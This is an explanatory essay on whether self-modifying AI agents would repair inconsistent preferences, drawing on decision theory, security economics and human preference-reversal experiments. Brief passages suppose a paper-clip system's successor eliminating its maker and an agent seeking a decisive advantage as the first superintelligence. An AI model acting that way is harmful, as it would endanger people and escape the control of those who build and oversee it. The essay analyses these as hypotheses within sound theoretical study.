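The invented damage of $100,000 is large because a bad edit can affect every later choice, whereas a bad trade loses money only once. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because they, like their makers, would face the problem of ensuring that a more capable system has the right goals.

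Salib imagines a system that makes paper clips and builds a more capable successor with a copy of its own goal. If the goal counts only the clips that each system makes itself, the successor gains by eliminating its maker, which competes with it for resources. Salib argues that a system faces much the same problem when it modifies its own code.

According to Salib, a system's behavior depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the danger, and giving the improved version the right goals. A system with only the first two will hold off on improving itself. A system with only the first may go ahead without seeing the danger, although Salib thinks this order is less likely. An agent may therefore estimate a low p either because it has learned to edit itself safely or because it hasn't understood what could go wrong.

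Salib's argument is mainly about gains in capability. A program that only stopped preferring C to A would be no more powerful than before, so it would be less dangerous to its former self than a more capable successor would be. But the edit would directly change the program's preferences, and Salib considers keeping goals intact the hard part of self-improvement.

The candidate's program could reduce the damage by keeping a backup. If restoring the old version limited the harm to $5,000, a 1% risk would add only $50 to the cost of repair, for a total of $500. But the backup helps only if someone chooses to restore it, and an edited program that judges by its new preferences might see no reason to. The backup is therefore more useful if the program's developers control it.

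### Repairing a flaw before anyone exploits it

Omohundro expected a self-improving system to repair even the flaws that nobody was exploiting. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, doubted that agents have any strong general reason to be so thorough. He was discussing inconsistent probabilities, which a clever bookie can exploit much as the dean exploits inconsistent preferences. An agent that doesn't expect to meet such bookies, or that has a policy of never betting, loses little by leaving the inconsistency alone and saves the effort of removing it.

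Even an agent that knows about a flaw and wants to remove it can wait until the first loss. Let R be the cost of repair, F the first loss, and q the probability that anyone ever exploits the flaw. Repairing now costs R, while waiting costs q × (F + R) on average, if the agent notices the loss and repairs itself at once. Repairing now is therefore cheaper only if

F > R × (1 − q) / q.

If repair costs $550 and the chance of exploitation is 10%, repairing now is better than waiting until after the first loss only if that loss would exceed $4,950. If the first loss would be only $60, the chance of exploitation would have to be above 90%.

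Companies face a similar choice when they have more security weaknesses than they can afford to fix. Böhme and Moore (2010) modelled a company that protects a $1 million asset against 25 kinds of attack. The company knows what each defence costs but, unlike the attacker, is unsure which attacks are cheapest to carry out. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest attack that still works, if it is profitable.

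| Company's uncertainty | Best number of defences if it can buy only at the start | Best number to buy at the start if it can add more later | Rounds with an attack if it can add more later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 9 | 6.1% |
| High | 0 | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high | 0 | 3 | 32.7% |

If the company can add defences later, it should buy fewer at the start the more uncertain it is, and let attacks reveal the weak points. At moderate uncertainty, waiting raised the share of rounds with an attack from 2.4% to 6.1%, but it also raised the return on security spending from 31.2% to 52.8%. The company always buys some defences before any attack, and Böhme and Moore found that at moderate uncertainty it should buy more of them in advance if defences involve costs it cannot recover, as an edit does. These results support a modest version of Omohundro's prediction,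 in which an agent repairs only the few flaws that exploiters are most likely to find.

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, make a stronger case for waiting. Their defender divides a budget B among possible routes of attack, and spending on a route makes it more expensive to use. The defender learns that a route exists only when an attacker uses it, and then gradually shifts money towards the routes that attackers use most. The attacker knows how the defender has divided the budget. Even so, over many attacks the attacker's average profit is hardly higher than it would be against the best fixed division that a fully informed defender could have chosen. In the simplest case, with N equally defensible routes and k attacks, the difference per attack is at most

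B × [√(ln N / 2k) + (ln N + 1) / k].

With 100 routes, this is about 62% of the budget after 20 attacks and 14% after 200. The guarantee is therefore weak for a candidate who meets the dean four times a year for five years, and much stronger for one who meets him forty times a year over the same period.

The theorem requires that the defender can move money freely and that no single attack is catastrophic. An agent can easily shift its attention from one kind of offer to another, but it can't take back half an edit and use it on a different flaw. The result therefore supports adjusting blocking rules after each loss more strongly than it supports postponing a repair.

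### What could make early repair worthwhile

Exploiters can learn too. When British banks began to require PINs for card payments, fraud in shops fell, but Böhme and Moore report that it rose sharply at foreign cash machines and in sales where the card was not present. Likewise, if an agent removes one cycle, the dean may move on to another, so the repair saves less than the full $1,200. The agent therefore has reason to look for related flaws at the same time. For example, the candidate's program could stop comparing salaries instead of just raising its $750 limit.

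Rising stakes do not by themselves require early repair. If the candidate's annual loss started at $240 and doubled every year, its losses would total $7,440 over five years, but it could avoid most of that by repairing the cycle after the first year. Waiting is dangerous when losses can jump suddenly. Gustafsson's lengthened pump could take more than $1 million in one payment, and if that first loss ruined the candidate, repairing the cycle afterward would be too late to help. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that waiting is the wrong approach to catastrophic attacks, because there is no next round. Bostrom describes another case with extreme stakes, in which an agent with almost unlimited goals could become the first superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Such an agent would place a very high value on improving its own reasoning.

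Early repair is more attractive when the candidate's program has many copies, because one audit and one edit can serve all of them. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, each with four encounters a year, and the audit and edit cost $300 together. Each copy still gives up a preference worth $150 and takes on a 0.1% risk of losing $100,000, so repair costs about $250 a copy. The rule still costs $370 a copy, assuming that its upkeep has to be paid for each one. Repair is now cheaper, although the rule was cheaper for a single program. An exploiter who finds the flaw in one copy can also use it against the rest, so he has more reason to look for it. But a bad edit would also reach every copy and cost $100 million in all, so it would be sensible to test the edit on a few copies first.

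All of this concerns flaws the agent already knows about. Finding the others can cost more than they would ever lose it. If an agent with 1,000 options spent one cent on imagining each possible pair, it would spend $4,995 before considering a single gamble. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds advance search to Böhme and Moore's security model, as an investment that reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs. But a search helps only if it finds weaknesses that matter. Barth and colleagues describe a system with many identical-looking routes, only one of which leads to something valuable. A defender who doesn't know which one has to protect all of them equally. With 100 routes, the attacker then earns 100 times the return he would against a defender who knew.

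Omohundro allows that a system might delete part of its utility function if storing that part takes a lot of resources and the system doesn't expect to use it. If an agent can reasonably delete a coherent preference to save storage, it can also leave an incoherent one alone when no choice is likely to depend on it. His prediction of self-repair is most plausible for flaws that are easy to find and would cause a large loss the first time they were exploited, or that many copies of the agent share. It gives us little reason to expect an agent to remove every flaw.

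### Bales's case against full immunity

Bales argues that making an advanced AI system completely immune to money pumps would plausibly not be worth it. Immunity has no value if the exploitation is purely hypothetical, and few exploiters may have the knowledge, motive and means to money-pump the system in practice. A coherent system is also still vulnerable to fraud, threats, economic pressure and traders who know more about the stock market, so a determined exploiter can use another method.

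The effort that goes into coherence could instead go into, for example, teaching the system more about finance, which would protect it from better-informed traders. Bales adds that coherence takes computation and that a coherent successor might pay for things the present system doesn't want.

He also offers some evidence, though he does not consider it decisive. Company boards compete fiercely and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Democracies change their preferences when a new party takes office, yet many countries remain democracies. Many animals come closer than people to satisfying the expected utility axioms, perhaps because a mind that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

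The boards are weaker evidence about single agents than they seem, because a single agent may not have to overrule anyone to repair its preferences. Making a board coherent may mean putting one member in charge, and the other members have good reasons to refuse, whatever the cycle costs the company.

The argument about other forms of exploitation depends on how easily exploiters can switch to them. If the dean could recover three-quarters of his $1,200 by fraud, repair would save the candidate only $300 and would not be worth its $550 cost. If he could recover half, repair would save $600, just enough to justify the cost. A money pump may be hard to replace, because the dean doesn't need to lie or threaten anyone, and the candidate agrees to every trade.

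The best reply to Bales accepts that perfect coherence requires too many resources. Arbital makes a narrower claim about highly optimized agents. If a flaw is simple enough for people to predict, such an agent has the resources to find and remove it in advance, and if the flaw does enough damage for people to care about, removing it is worthwhile. The remaining flaws would be harmless or too complicated for people to foresee, so the agent would look coherent to us.

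This is persuasive about the effort the audit takes, but a flaw that is easy to find may still be risky to edit. An agent can also look coherent without repairing anything. If the candidate follows a good blocking rule, an observer who expects them to go round the cycle will be wrong, even though their preferences are still cyclic. Arbital makes an exception for powerful systems whose makers prevent them from improving themselves or building other agents.

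The two positions are fairly close. Neither implies that a capable system would keep paying the dean $60 to go round three contracts, or that it would remove every possible inconsistency. Bales thinks that development will push AI systems towards coherence, especially in situations that come up often or carry a serious risk of exploitation. He suggests that a system might settle for immunity to the methods people can use. That might not be enough against other AI systems, and Bales notes that an adversary with access to a system's source code could find some forms of exploitation easier.

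### Can a flawed agent trust its own estimates?

The agent has to estimate all these downsides with faculties that may be flawed. This is less of a problem when the flaw affects only some of its preferences. Arbital describes a passenger who spends $150 on taxi rides through three cities and back to the starting point. Because the passenger consistently prefers more money to less, they can count the trip as a loss without knowing any decision theory.

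The risk of a bad edit is harder to judge. The comparison multiplies the probability of damage by its size, as expected utility theory prescribes, but an agent that violates Independence may not weigh risks this way. Suppose it gives a 0.1% risk as much weight as a 1% risk. It will then put the cost of the repair at $1,450, when the standard calculation gives $550, and will choose to tolerate $1,200 in losses instead. An agent that overreacts to small risks could therefore keep its Independence violation because fixing it carries a small risk. An agent that ignores small risks would edit itself too readily.

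An agent may also undercount its losses. If it has forty encounters a year but notices only four, it will choose the rule, expecting to pay $370. The rule will actually cost $1,450, $900 more than repair.

The agent could try to improve its estimates first, but then it would have to estimate whether that was worthwhile, and so on. It can stop this regress by setting a small fixed budget for the investigation. It can also ask an adviser who doesn't share its flaw to check the estimates independently. Bostrom points out that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence and knowledge. The agent still has to judge whether the adviser is reliable, but that may be easier than judging itself.

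Alternatively, the agent can do without most of the estimates and correct whatever has already cost it money. In Barth and colleagues' model, the defender needs no information about what attackers want, because their attacks reveal it. Arbital similarly notes that an agent can remove inconsistencies in its preferences one by one because each has caused a clear loss, without ever recognizing them as irrational. An agent that learned this way would become coherent where it had suffered losses but might remain incoherent elsewhere, much like the products of evolution and markets that Omohundro expected self-improving systems to surpass. It would also have to notice its losses and survive them, so it would still need its own estimates to guard against a loss too large to survive.

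## Would repair end in an expected-utility maximizer?

Suppose the dean's candidate repairs every flaw that exposes them to a loss. They stop preferring C to A, correct how they choose between gambles, and continue until no series of offers could leave them with a sure loss. Omohundro expected such an agent to become an expected-utility maximizer. He is right only if every departure from the four axioms can lead to a sure loss, because the agent stops making repairs once no such loss is possible.

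### Is there a coherence theorem?

Writers on AI risk have often cited "coherence theorems" as showing that an agent will follow dominated strategies unless it acts as an expected-utility maximizer. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Elliott Thornley (EJT) checked the theorems these writers cite and found none with that conclusion.

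The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes the axioms and doesn't mention losses. Dutch book theorems are about sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences already satisfy Completeness and Transitivity, two of the four axioms in question. EJT traced the claim to Omohundro's 2007 paper. In EJT's view, Omohundro mistook having no cycles for having a complete ranking, and overlooked Continuity.

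One critic replied with a short theorem. Suppose an agent can put a price on any move from one situation to another, and would pay to go from X to Y and from Y to Z. If it would also go from Z back to X for nothing, an exploiter could lead it around the loop and keep the payments. An agent that can't be pumped must therefore demand compensation for going from Z to X. EJT accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. Because the agent has a price for every move, the proof also assumes Completeness, as the critic acknowledged.

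Another critic thought the complete class theorem was good enough, and challenged EJT to describe a powerful agent that avoids domination but isn't covered by the theorem. EJT's example was an agent like the owner of the Fabergé egg, who cannot compare the egg with a wedding album but is protected by the refusal rule. This shows that an agent can avoid domination without complete preferences, but not that such agents are likely.

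A more practical reply is that EJT's proof requires the agent to know in advance which trades it will be offered, and real agents seldom do. An agent that valued the egg and the album equally would refuse to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, and it wouldn't need to remember or predict anything to do so. This gives an agent with gaps some reason to close them. But closing the gap has a drawback, because the agent would then swap the album for the egg plus a cent, which its present preferences don't support.

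In his comments on EJT's article, Gustafsson objected that the refusal rule is a form of resolute choice, which he had already criticised in his book. He added that an agent can avoid these pumps just as well by having complete preferences, so immunity alone doesn't justify the rule. That is true, but by the same reasoning it doesn't justify Completeness either.

Gustafsson's defence of the other axioms relies on Completeness. His argument for Transitivity assumes Completeness, his argument for Independence assumes both, and his argument for Continuity assumes all three. Even without Completeness, an agent can be exploited if it has cyclic preferences, or if it violates Independence in the plainest way, by preferring X to Y but preferring a gamble on Y to the same gamble on X. An agent that repaired only these flaws could leave its preferences incomplete. Bales suspects that the money pump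 against incomplete preferences works if the aim is only to model how an AI system behaves, but he doesn't defend this at length.

### A flaw that never causes a sure loss

Continuity is a problem for Omohundro's prediction even if every agent has complete preferences. Take the person who won't accept any risk of sudden death for a second candy bar. Let T stand for two bars, and T− for two bars and a penny less. The person prefers T− to one bar, and one bar to any gamble between T and death. By Transitivity, they prefer T− to the gamble as well, however small the risk r. If they had a utility function, it would have to satisfy

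u(T−) > (1 − r)·u(T) + r·u(death) for every r above zero.

As r shrinks towards zero, the right-hand side approaches u(T), so u(T−) would have to be at least as large as u(T). But the person would rather keep the penny, so no utility function fits.

An expected-utility maximizer who pays a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death must value avoiding death at $10,000 or more. For a one-in-a-billion risk the figure is $10 million, and for one in a trillion it is $10 billion. The candy lover pays the penny however small the risk, so no finite figure is high enough. Yet they never suffer a sure loss, because each penny slightly reduces their risk of death.

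Gustafsson therefore needs a stronger principle here, on which it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for a change that is arbitrarily likely to make no difference. He concedes that this may be less plausible than his usual ban on sure losses. He also mentions a decision rule called Stochastic Leximin, which compares gambles by their worst outcomes first and uses the better outcomes only to break ties. It satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, and no money pump can force a sure loss on an agent that follows it. By Omohundro's standard, such an agent would have nothing to repair, but it would still not be an expected-utility maximizer.

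An advanced agent might decide to remove the flaw anyway, but Bales sees no strong reason to expect this. He imagines an AI system that promotes wellbeing and regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would accept a fixed loss to reduce the chance of such suffering, however small the reduction. A swindler might ask it for £100 and promise something of infinite value in return. The system would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether it could do more good with the £100 elsewhere, so the swindler might well get nothing.

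Bales notes that we could still model such agents, because some representation theorems do without Continuity. In a simple case, the agent scores each option with a list of numbers, such as one for survival and one for candy, and compares options on the second only when they tie on the first. But almost any two real actions differ slightly in how dangerous they are, so an agent that put survival strictly first would rarely consider candy. It would behave much like an expected-utility maximizer that cared only about its chance of survival. The gap at Continuity may therefore matter less for predicting behaviour than for the theory.

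### Two people and a pizza

The strongest case for going further concerns gaps in preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that if an agent is made of parts that can veto each other, closing the gaps in advance makes the agent do better by every part's standards. Their example is two friends who have to share a pizza.

| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
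|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

John and David start with a cheese pizza and receive three offers, each to swap their current pizza for one with a different, randomly chosen topping. They accept only if both prefer the new pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy less than either and David likes it more. One of them therefore vetoes any swap between anchovy and the other two, so the pair has no preference between anchovy and either one.

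John and David could sign a contract before the offers arrive. John would give up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David would give up his on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. David might lose by this if the second kind of swap came up much more often, so Wentworth and Lorell instead use a lottery at signing to decide whether each veto is given up. They choose the odds so that the chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same.

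They leave the numbers open, but we can fill them in by supposing that each offer is equally likely to be any of the four toppings the friends don't have. Without a contract, they finish with anchovy 9 times in 64. If only John gives up his veto, this rises to 13 in 64, and if both do, it falls to 7 in 64. So John should always give his up, and David should do so with a probability q for which

13 − 6q = 9, or q = 2/3.

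| Final pizza | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4/64 | 1/64 |
| Pepperoni | 14/64 | 17/64 |
| Anchovy | 9/64 | 9/64 |
| Sausage | 37/64 | 37/64 |

The contract turns some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni and changes nothing else. Each friend's expected utility rises by 3/64, from about 3.23 to 3.28.

Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to any agent that prefers one option to another and cannot compare a third with either. They argue that as long as such a trio exists, some contract will improve the agent's prospects. When no such trio is left, the agent can treat options it still can't compare as tied and number all its options from worst to best. In the example, David keeps his veto one time in three, and pepperoni and anchovy then count as tied. If someone later offered a slightly better pepperoni pizza that David still liked less than anchovy, the offer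 would create a new trio and a reason for another contract.

This fits Omohundro's remark that irrationality in a whole system often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational. John and David each have a utility function, but the pair lacks one. They are also better placed than the company board, where the smallest repair put one member in charge. Their vetoes produce gaps in the pair's preferences instead of a cycle, and both friends can gain from closing those gaps. They may still haggle over the terms, because if both gave up their vetoes for certain, David would gain only 1/64 and John 7/64.

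### Does the agent need the contract?

EJT replied that the friends miss out only because they judge each offer as if it were the last. If they could see that accepting anchovy would lead to pepperoni, they could plan to make both swaps without changing their preferences. Without that foresight, they would never know what they had missed, so they would feel no pressure to change.

*Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges that its traders are oddly inconsistent, because they think ahead when they sign the contract but not when the offers come. It answers that someone else, such as a designer, may do the thinking ahead, or that evolution or a training process may have the same effect. EJT accepts that this could happen. But that would be a reason for developers to complete the preferences of a short-sighted system, whereas Omohundro's prediction was about agents that repair themselves.

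EJT also showed that closing a gap need not help. Suppose a short-sighted agent choosing between the egg and the album picks the egg with probability p. Half the time, picking the album would lead to an egg plus a dollar, and the other half, picking the egg would lead to an album plus a dollar. The agent misses the better result with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ whatever p is. A fixed preference helps only if one situation is more likely than the other. If the odds were 60 to 40, always making the choice that is more often better would cut the misses to 40%, and only foresight could reduce them further.

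Wentworth and Lorell list further problems themselves. For instance, the parts may disagree about which offers are coming, so that no odds suit them both, although they could perhaps make up the difference with side bets. One reader pointed out that contracts can be expensive and cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that two people who keep their valuations private cannot always make every trade that would benefit them both. Another reader imagined John and David dying on a desert island when a rescue boat arrives with room for one, and expected the bargaining to break down. This objection seems less damaging, because both would do better by tossing a coin for the seat than by staying behind.

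An agent may also have a gap because it lacks the information or computing time to compare two options, rather than because its parts disagree. In that case, there are no separate parties to make a contract.

Even complete success would not make the agent an expected-utility maximizer. Ranking the pizzas from worst to best determines which one the friends would choose, but not what risks they should take to get it. The argument also assumes that the agent's preferences have no cycles. It supports Completeness and Transitivity, but Independence and Continuity would need separate arguments.

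### A force without a destination

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues for the weaker conclusion that incoherent preferences create incentives for change. These incentives can affect the agent itself, the people or processes that produce it, and its chances against more coherent competitors. They don't guarantee that the agent will become fully coherent.

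She was answering Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who had argued that we can't predict behaviour from coherence alone, because any behaviour fits some utility function. Grace replies that what matters is the preferences an agent actually has. Suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than they had at $5. An observer could explain these trades by supposing that the program likes talking to gym salesmen. But if the program really wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change.

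Grace makes the same point with two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the evening, while the other can't agree whether to go climbing or swimming, so neither partner will let the car move. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once its couple agrees. Like Omohundro, she attributes the incoherence to a conflict between parts of the agent, and she expects that conflict to cause the change.

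She also expects a reformed agent to resemble its former self. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride dolphins. The reformed agent will waste less and so pursue its goals more effectively. But she doesn't know how strong the force is, and notes that people still violate the axioms in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. She also assumes that an incoherent agent will want to reform by its own standards. The deadlock over the candidate's three repairs makes that doubtful.

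In the discussion under Grace's article, Shah agreed with much of this. He thought the argument works if we assume that a system already cares about fairly simple things, although he too was unsure how strong the effect would be. He doubted the earlier step, from a system being intelligent to its caring about anything. Grace's summary for AI Impacts, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), accordingly predicts some pressure towards coherence only if the system is already at least slightly goal-directed.

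Richard Ngo worried instead that nobody can yet say what it means for a real system to have coherent preferences inside it. He compared expected utility to the health points of a character in a computer game, which are related to real health but wouldn't help anyone design an artificial liver. Another reader suggested that an agent might install a simple hack against one pump, which would weaken the pressure to become coherent. The candidate's blocking rules are hacks of this kind. For agents that face many linked gambles, Camara's trilemma suggests that the pressure can even push them away from coherence.

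Bales accepts that such a force exists but expects it to act mainly in situations that are common or that carry a serious risk of exploitation. He adds that we could not predict a system's choices from its coherence alone, since we would also need to know roughly what it values. We might learn that from how developers train such systems, or from a general tendency towards simple goals.

These views would lead us to expect different things from a capable system that had spent years repairing itself.

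| View | Distinctive prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | It is coherent even in situations it has never met | It knows of a flaw that would be cheap to fix, and leaves it alone |
| Wentworth and Lorell | It closes its gaps, and identical systems may end up with different rankings because of the lottery | It sees ahead, misses no gains and still has gaps |
| Grace | It wants much the same things as before, with less internal conflict | Its repairs often give it unrelated goals |
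| Bales | It is most coherent where situations are common or exploiters are a threat | It is just as coherent in rare, harmless situations |

EJT's position allows a far-sighted system to keep its gaps indefinitely. To test for a gap, we could offer the system a choice between the egg and the album many times, then add a dollar to the egg and repeat the offers. An indifferent system would now always take the egg, while a system with a gap might still take either. Shah's doubt applies to systems that don't care about outcomes at all. We would have no reason to expect such a system to become more coherent, however capable it was, because nothing that happened to it would count as a loss.

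## Do people correct inconsistent choices that cost them money?

Psychologists and economists have tested on people much of the sequence that Omohundro predicted for machines. They found inconsistencies in people's choices, traded against them for real money and recorded what people did after losing. Their usual example is preference reversal, in which someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they turned down.

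### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A typical experiment pairs a safe bet with a long shot. The safe bet gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The long shot gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Their average payoffs are almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85. Subjects say which bet they would rather play. They also imagine owning each bet and state the lowest price at which they would sell it. The experimenter then draws a random offer and buys the bet if the offer is at least that high. Overstating the price can't raise the offer, so subjects do best to answer honestly.

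The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that many people choose a safe bet over a long shot but ask a higher price for the long shot. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reports that in their experiment with real payoffs, 32.1% of choices showed this reversal and only 4.8% showed the opposite one. Careless mistakes alone would probably have produced a more even split.

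The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit earlier evidence of preference reversals, but their subjects reversed preferences too. Standard reversals made up 26.4% of choices among subjects who played for real money and 29.0% among those on a fixed fee. The economist Glenn Harrison later calculated that inconsistent answers in a similar experiment had cost subjects only about 0.64 cents per decision. Braga thinks the true cost could be several times higher, but even four times as much would be less than three cents, so subjects had little reason to look for a flaw in their answers.

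A trader can make the flaw more expensive. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. The trader sells them the long shot for $5, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for $3, leaving them with no bet and $2 less than they started with.

This mostly has a different cause from the cycle of the dean's candidate, though the two look alike. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman examined 620 reversals in which a preset sum, say $4, fell between the subject's prices for the two bets. The subjects had also chosen between that sum and each bet. Someone with cyclic preferences would take the long shot over $4, $4 over the safe bet, and the safe bet over the long shot. Only 10% of the cases fit this pattern. In 65.5%, the subject chose the sum over either bet, despite having priced the long shot above it.

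Most of these people's choices were therefore consistent with each other, but not with the price they gave the long shot. One explanation is that people naming a price start from the prize and adjust too little for the odds. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, found fewer reversals when people valued a bet by naming an equally attractive probability of winning instead of a sum of money.

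Some reversals may also be slips. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed existing data and found that when the incentives reward truthful answers, stable preferences plus random error explain the results as well as any model could. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* reports that playing the bets out, even without paying anyone, is enough to make the answers fit such a model. On either explanation, a person could remove the inconsistency by pricing bets more carefully, without changing which bets they prefer.

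### What people did after losing money

In *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) actually carried out the trades. Their subjects chose between the bets in six pairs and priced all twelve bets. The experimenters told one of two groups that they might carry out any transaction that matched the subjects' answers, but did not mention a money pump. They then took each subject in that group through one round of trades for every pair the subject had reversed. Both groups then repeated the whole experiment.

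| | Reversals per subject, first run | Reversals per subject, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Money pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Reversals fell by a third in the group that lost money and by a ninth in the other group. But the first group began with more reversals and ended at about the same level as the other, so part of its improvement may have been a return to the usual rate. The price gap, which is the difference between the two prices in a reversed pair and the amount a trader can take, shrank by similar amounts in both groups ($1.50 and $1.38). This suggests that practice caused some of the improvement. After the trades, subjects still reversed more than a quarter of the pairs.

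Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, got much faster results by making the loss more obvious. Their 83 subjects saw one pair of bets at a time, stated a preference and a fair price for each bet, and knew that they would have to honour any trade their answers implied. If the answers conflicted, the experimenters immediately took the subject's money and asked about the same pair again, until the answers agreed. The 29 subjects who gave conflicting answers on the first pair needed an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. Only five of them gave conflicting answers on the second pair, and none did on the third.

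Practice alone is unlikely to explain this. By the third pair, 40 subjects had lost money at least once, and only one of them reversed again. Six of the other 43 reversed, even though they had answered consistently on the first two pairs and might have been expected to be the more careful group.

However, as Braga points out, these subjects had no chance of playing the bets. They could protect themselves by putting any two prices in the right order, whatever they thought of the bets. The experiment therefore shows that people quickly learn to give answers that a trader can't exploit, but it can't show whether their preferences changed.

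In *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003), subjects eliminated their preference reversals by lowering the prices they put on the riskier bets, and kept the same order of preference. The correction also carried over to hypothetical choices that nobody was exploiting. According to *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007), some of these choices were about environmental experiences, such as a chance to see a grizzly bear.

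In a 2007 follow-up that Loomes and colleagues also describe, Cherry and Shogren found that the lesson tended to lower the prices people later put on unrelated long shots. If people generally overprice long shots, this was a useful correction well beyond the original flaw. But people might also have become wary after a bad experience, which would make them turn down some good bets too.

The candidate could not decide which of three preferences to give up. The subjects in Cherry and colleagues' study seem to have found a similar decision easy, perhaps because they were more certain which bet they wanted than how much it was worth.

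### Markets without a money pump

Outside the laboratory, people rarely meet such an obvious money pump. Loomes and colleagues think it occurs mainly in confidence tricks. They think people probably avoid these more by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers on the doorstep, than by having consistent preferences. Such exploit-blocking rules work for people who have never examined their preferences.

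Loomes and colleagues had 175 students buy and sell two bets in small auctions to see what people learn from ordinary trading. The long shot gave a 19% chance of £18, and the safer bet gave an 81% chance of £4. Each auction ran six times, and after every round the students learned the market price and whether they had traded. At the end, they chose between the two bets. One randomly selected decision counted for real, and the students earned an average of £7.06.

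| Students who reversed | Standard, round 1 | Opposite, round 1 | Standard, round 6 | Opposite, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by selling prices | 49 | 10 | 42 | 19 |
| Judged by buying prices | 39 | 10 | 41 | 12 |

The total number of reversals rose slightly on both measures. The students did learn to be more consistent in another way. At first they asked much more to sell a bet than they would pay to buy it, and that gap shrank. But their prices still did not agree with their choices.

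A 1996 experiment by James Cox and Grether had suggested that markets correct reversals. Over five rounds of one type of auction, standard reversals fell from 75.0% of safe-bet choices to 27.8%, while opposite reversals rose from 8.3% of long-shot choices to 33.3%. The market price in these auctions was the second-lowest asking price, and sellers tended to move their prices towards it. Loomes and colleagues argue that this would lower asking prices most for the long shot, because sellers disagree most about its value. Standard reversals could then become rarer without anyone learning what the bets were worth to them.

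Real stakes and familiarity with the goods may do more to reduce inconsistent choices than repeated trading does. In a 1994 experiment by Peter Bohm, finance students and bank employees compared about $200 in three months with about $240 in fifteen months. When the payments were hypothetical, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment put a higher price on the later one. Among 32 students bidding for actual payments, the figure was 15%, and the opposite reversal was about as common. Nobody had exploited these students first, so taking a choice more seriously may be enough to make an agent more consistent.

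### Seeing the flaw without paying for it

In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, Lichtenstein talked a student through an imaginary money pump. The student had considered the safe bet and the long shot described earlier, with points in place of cents. He had chosen the safe bet all three times, but had most recently priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550.

The student agreed that this was strange but did not want to change it. Lichtenstein then pretended to sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 401. Before she had finished, he remarked that he was losing money, and he accepted that she could repeat the trades indefinitely.

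He still could not say what he would change. Pricing the long shot below 400 would make him "look rational", but the bet was worth more to him than that. He would not be happier playing the long shot either. He kept all three answers to the end of the interview, although he thought he might change something if he had longer to consider it. Much like the dean's candidate, he saw the flaw and understood its cost but did not know how to fix it.

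One student is only an anecdote, and other people have corrected their answers without losing any money. Cherry and Shogren taught some subjects about money pumps with hypothetical examples, and they corrected their answers much as those who had lost real money did. They may have seen a reason to change, or they may just have learned which answers the experimenters considered foolish. Information about the bets alone seems to have less effect. In a 1982 experiment, Robert Reilly told subjects the average value of each bet, and reversals became less common but remained frequent.

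### Treating linked decisions one at a time

People can also lose money when nobody trades against them, through narrow bracketing, or making each decision separately. Tversky and Kahneman gave the classic example in 1981. They asked people to make two decisions together:

- gain $240 for certain, or take a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- lose $750 for certain, or take a 75% chance of losing $1,000

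In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, 73% of subjects took the certain gain and gambled on the loss. Together these choices give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When the researchers showed people the combined gambles, everyone chose the better one.

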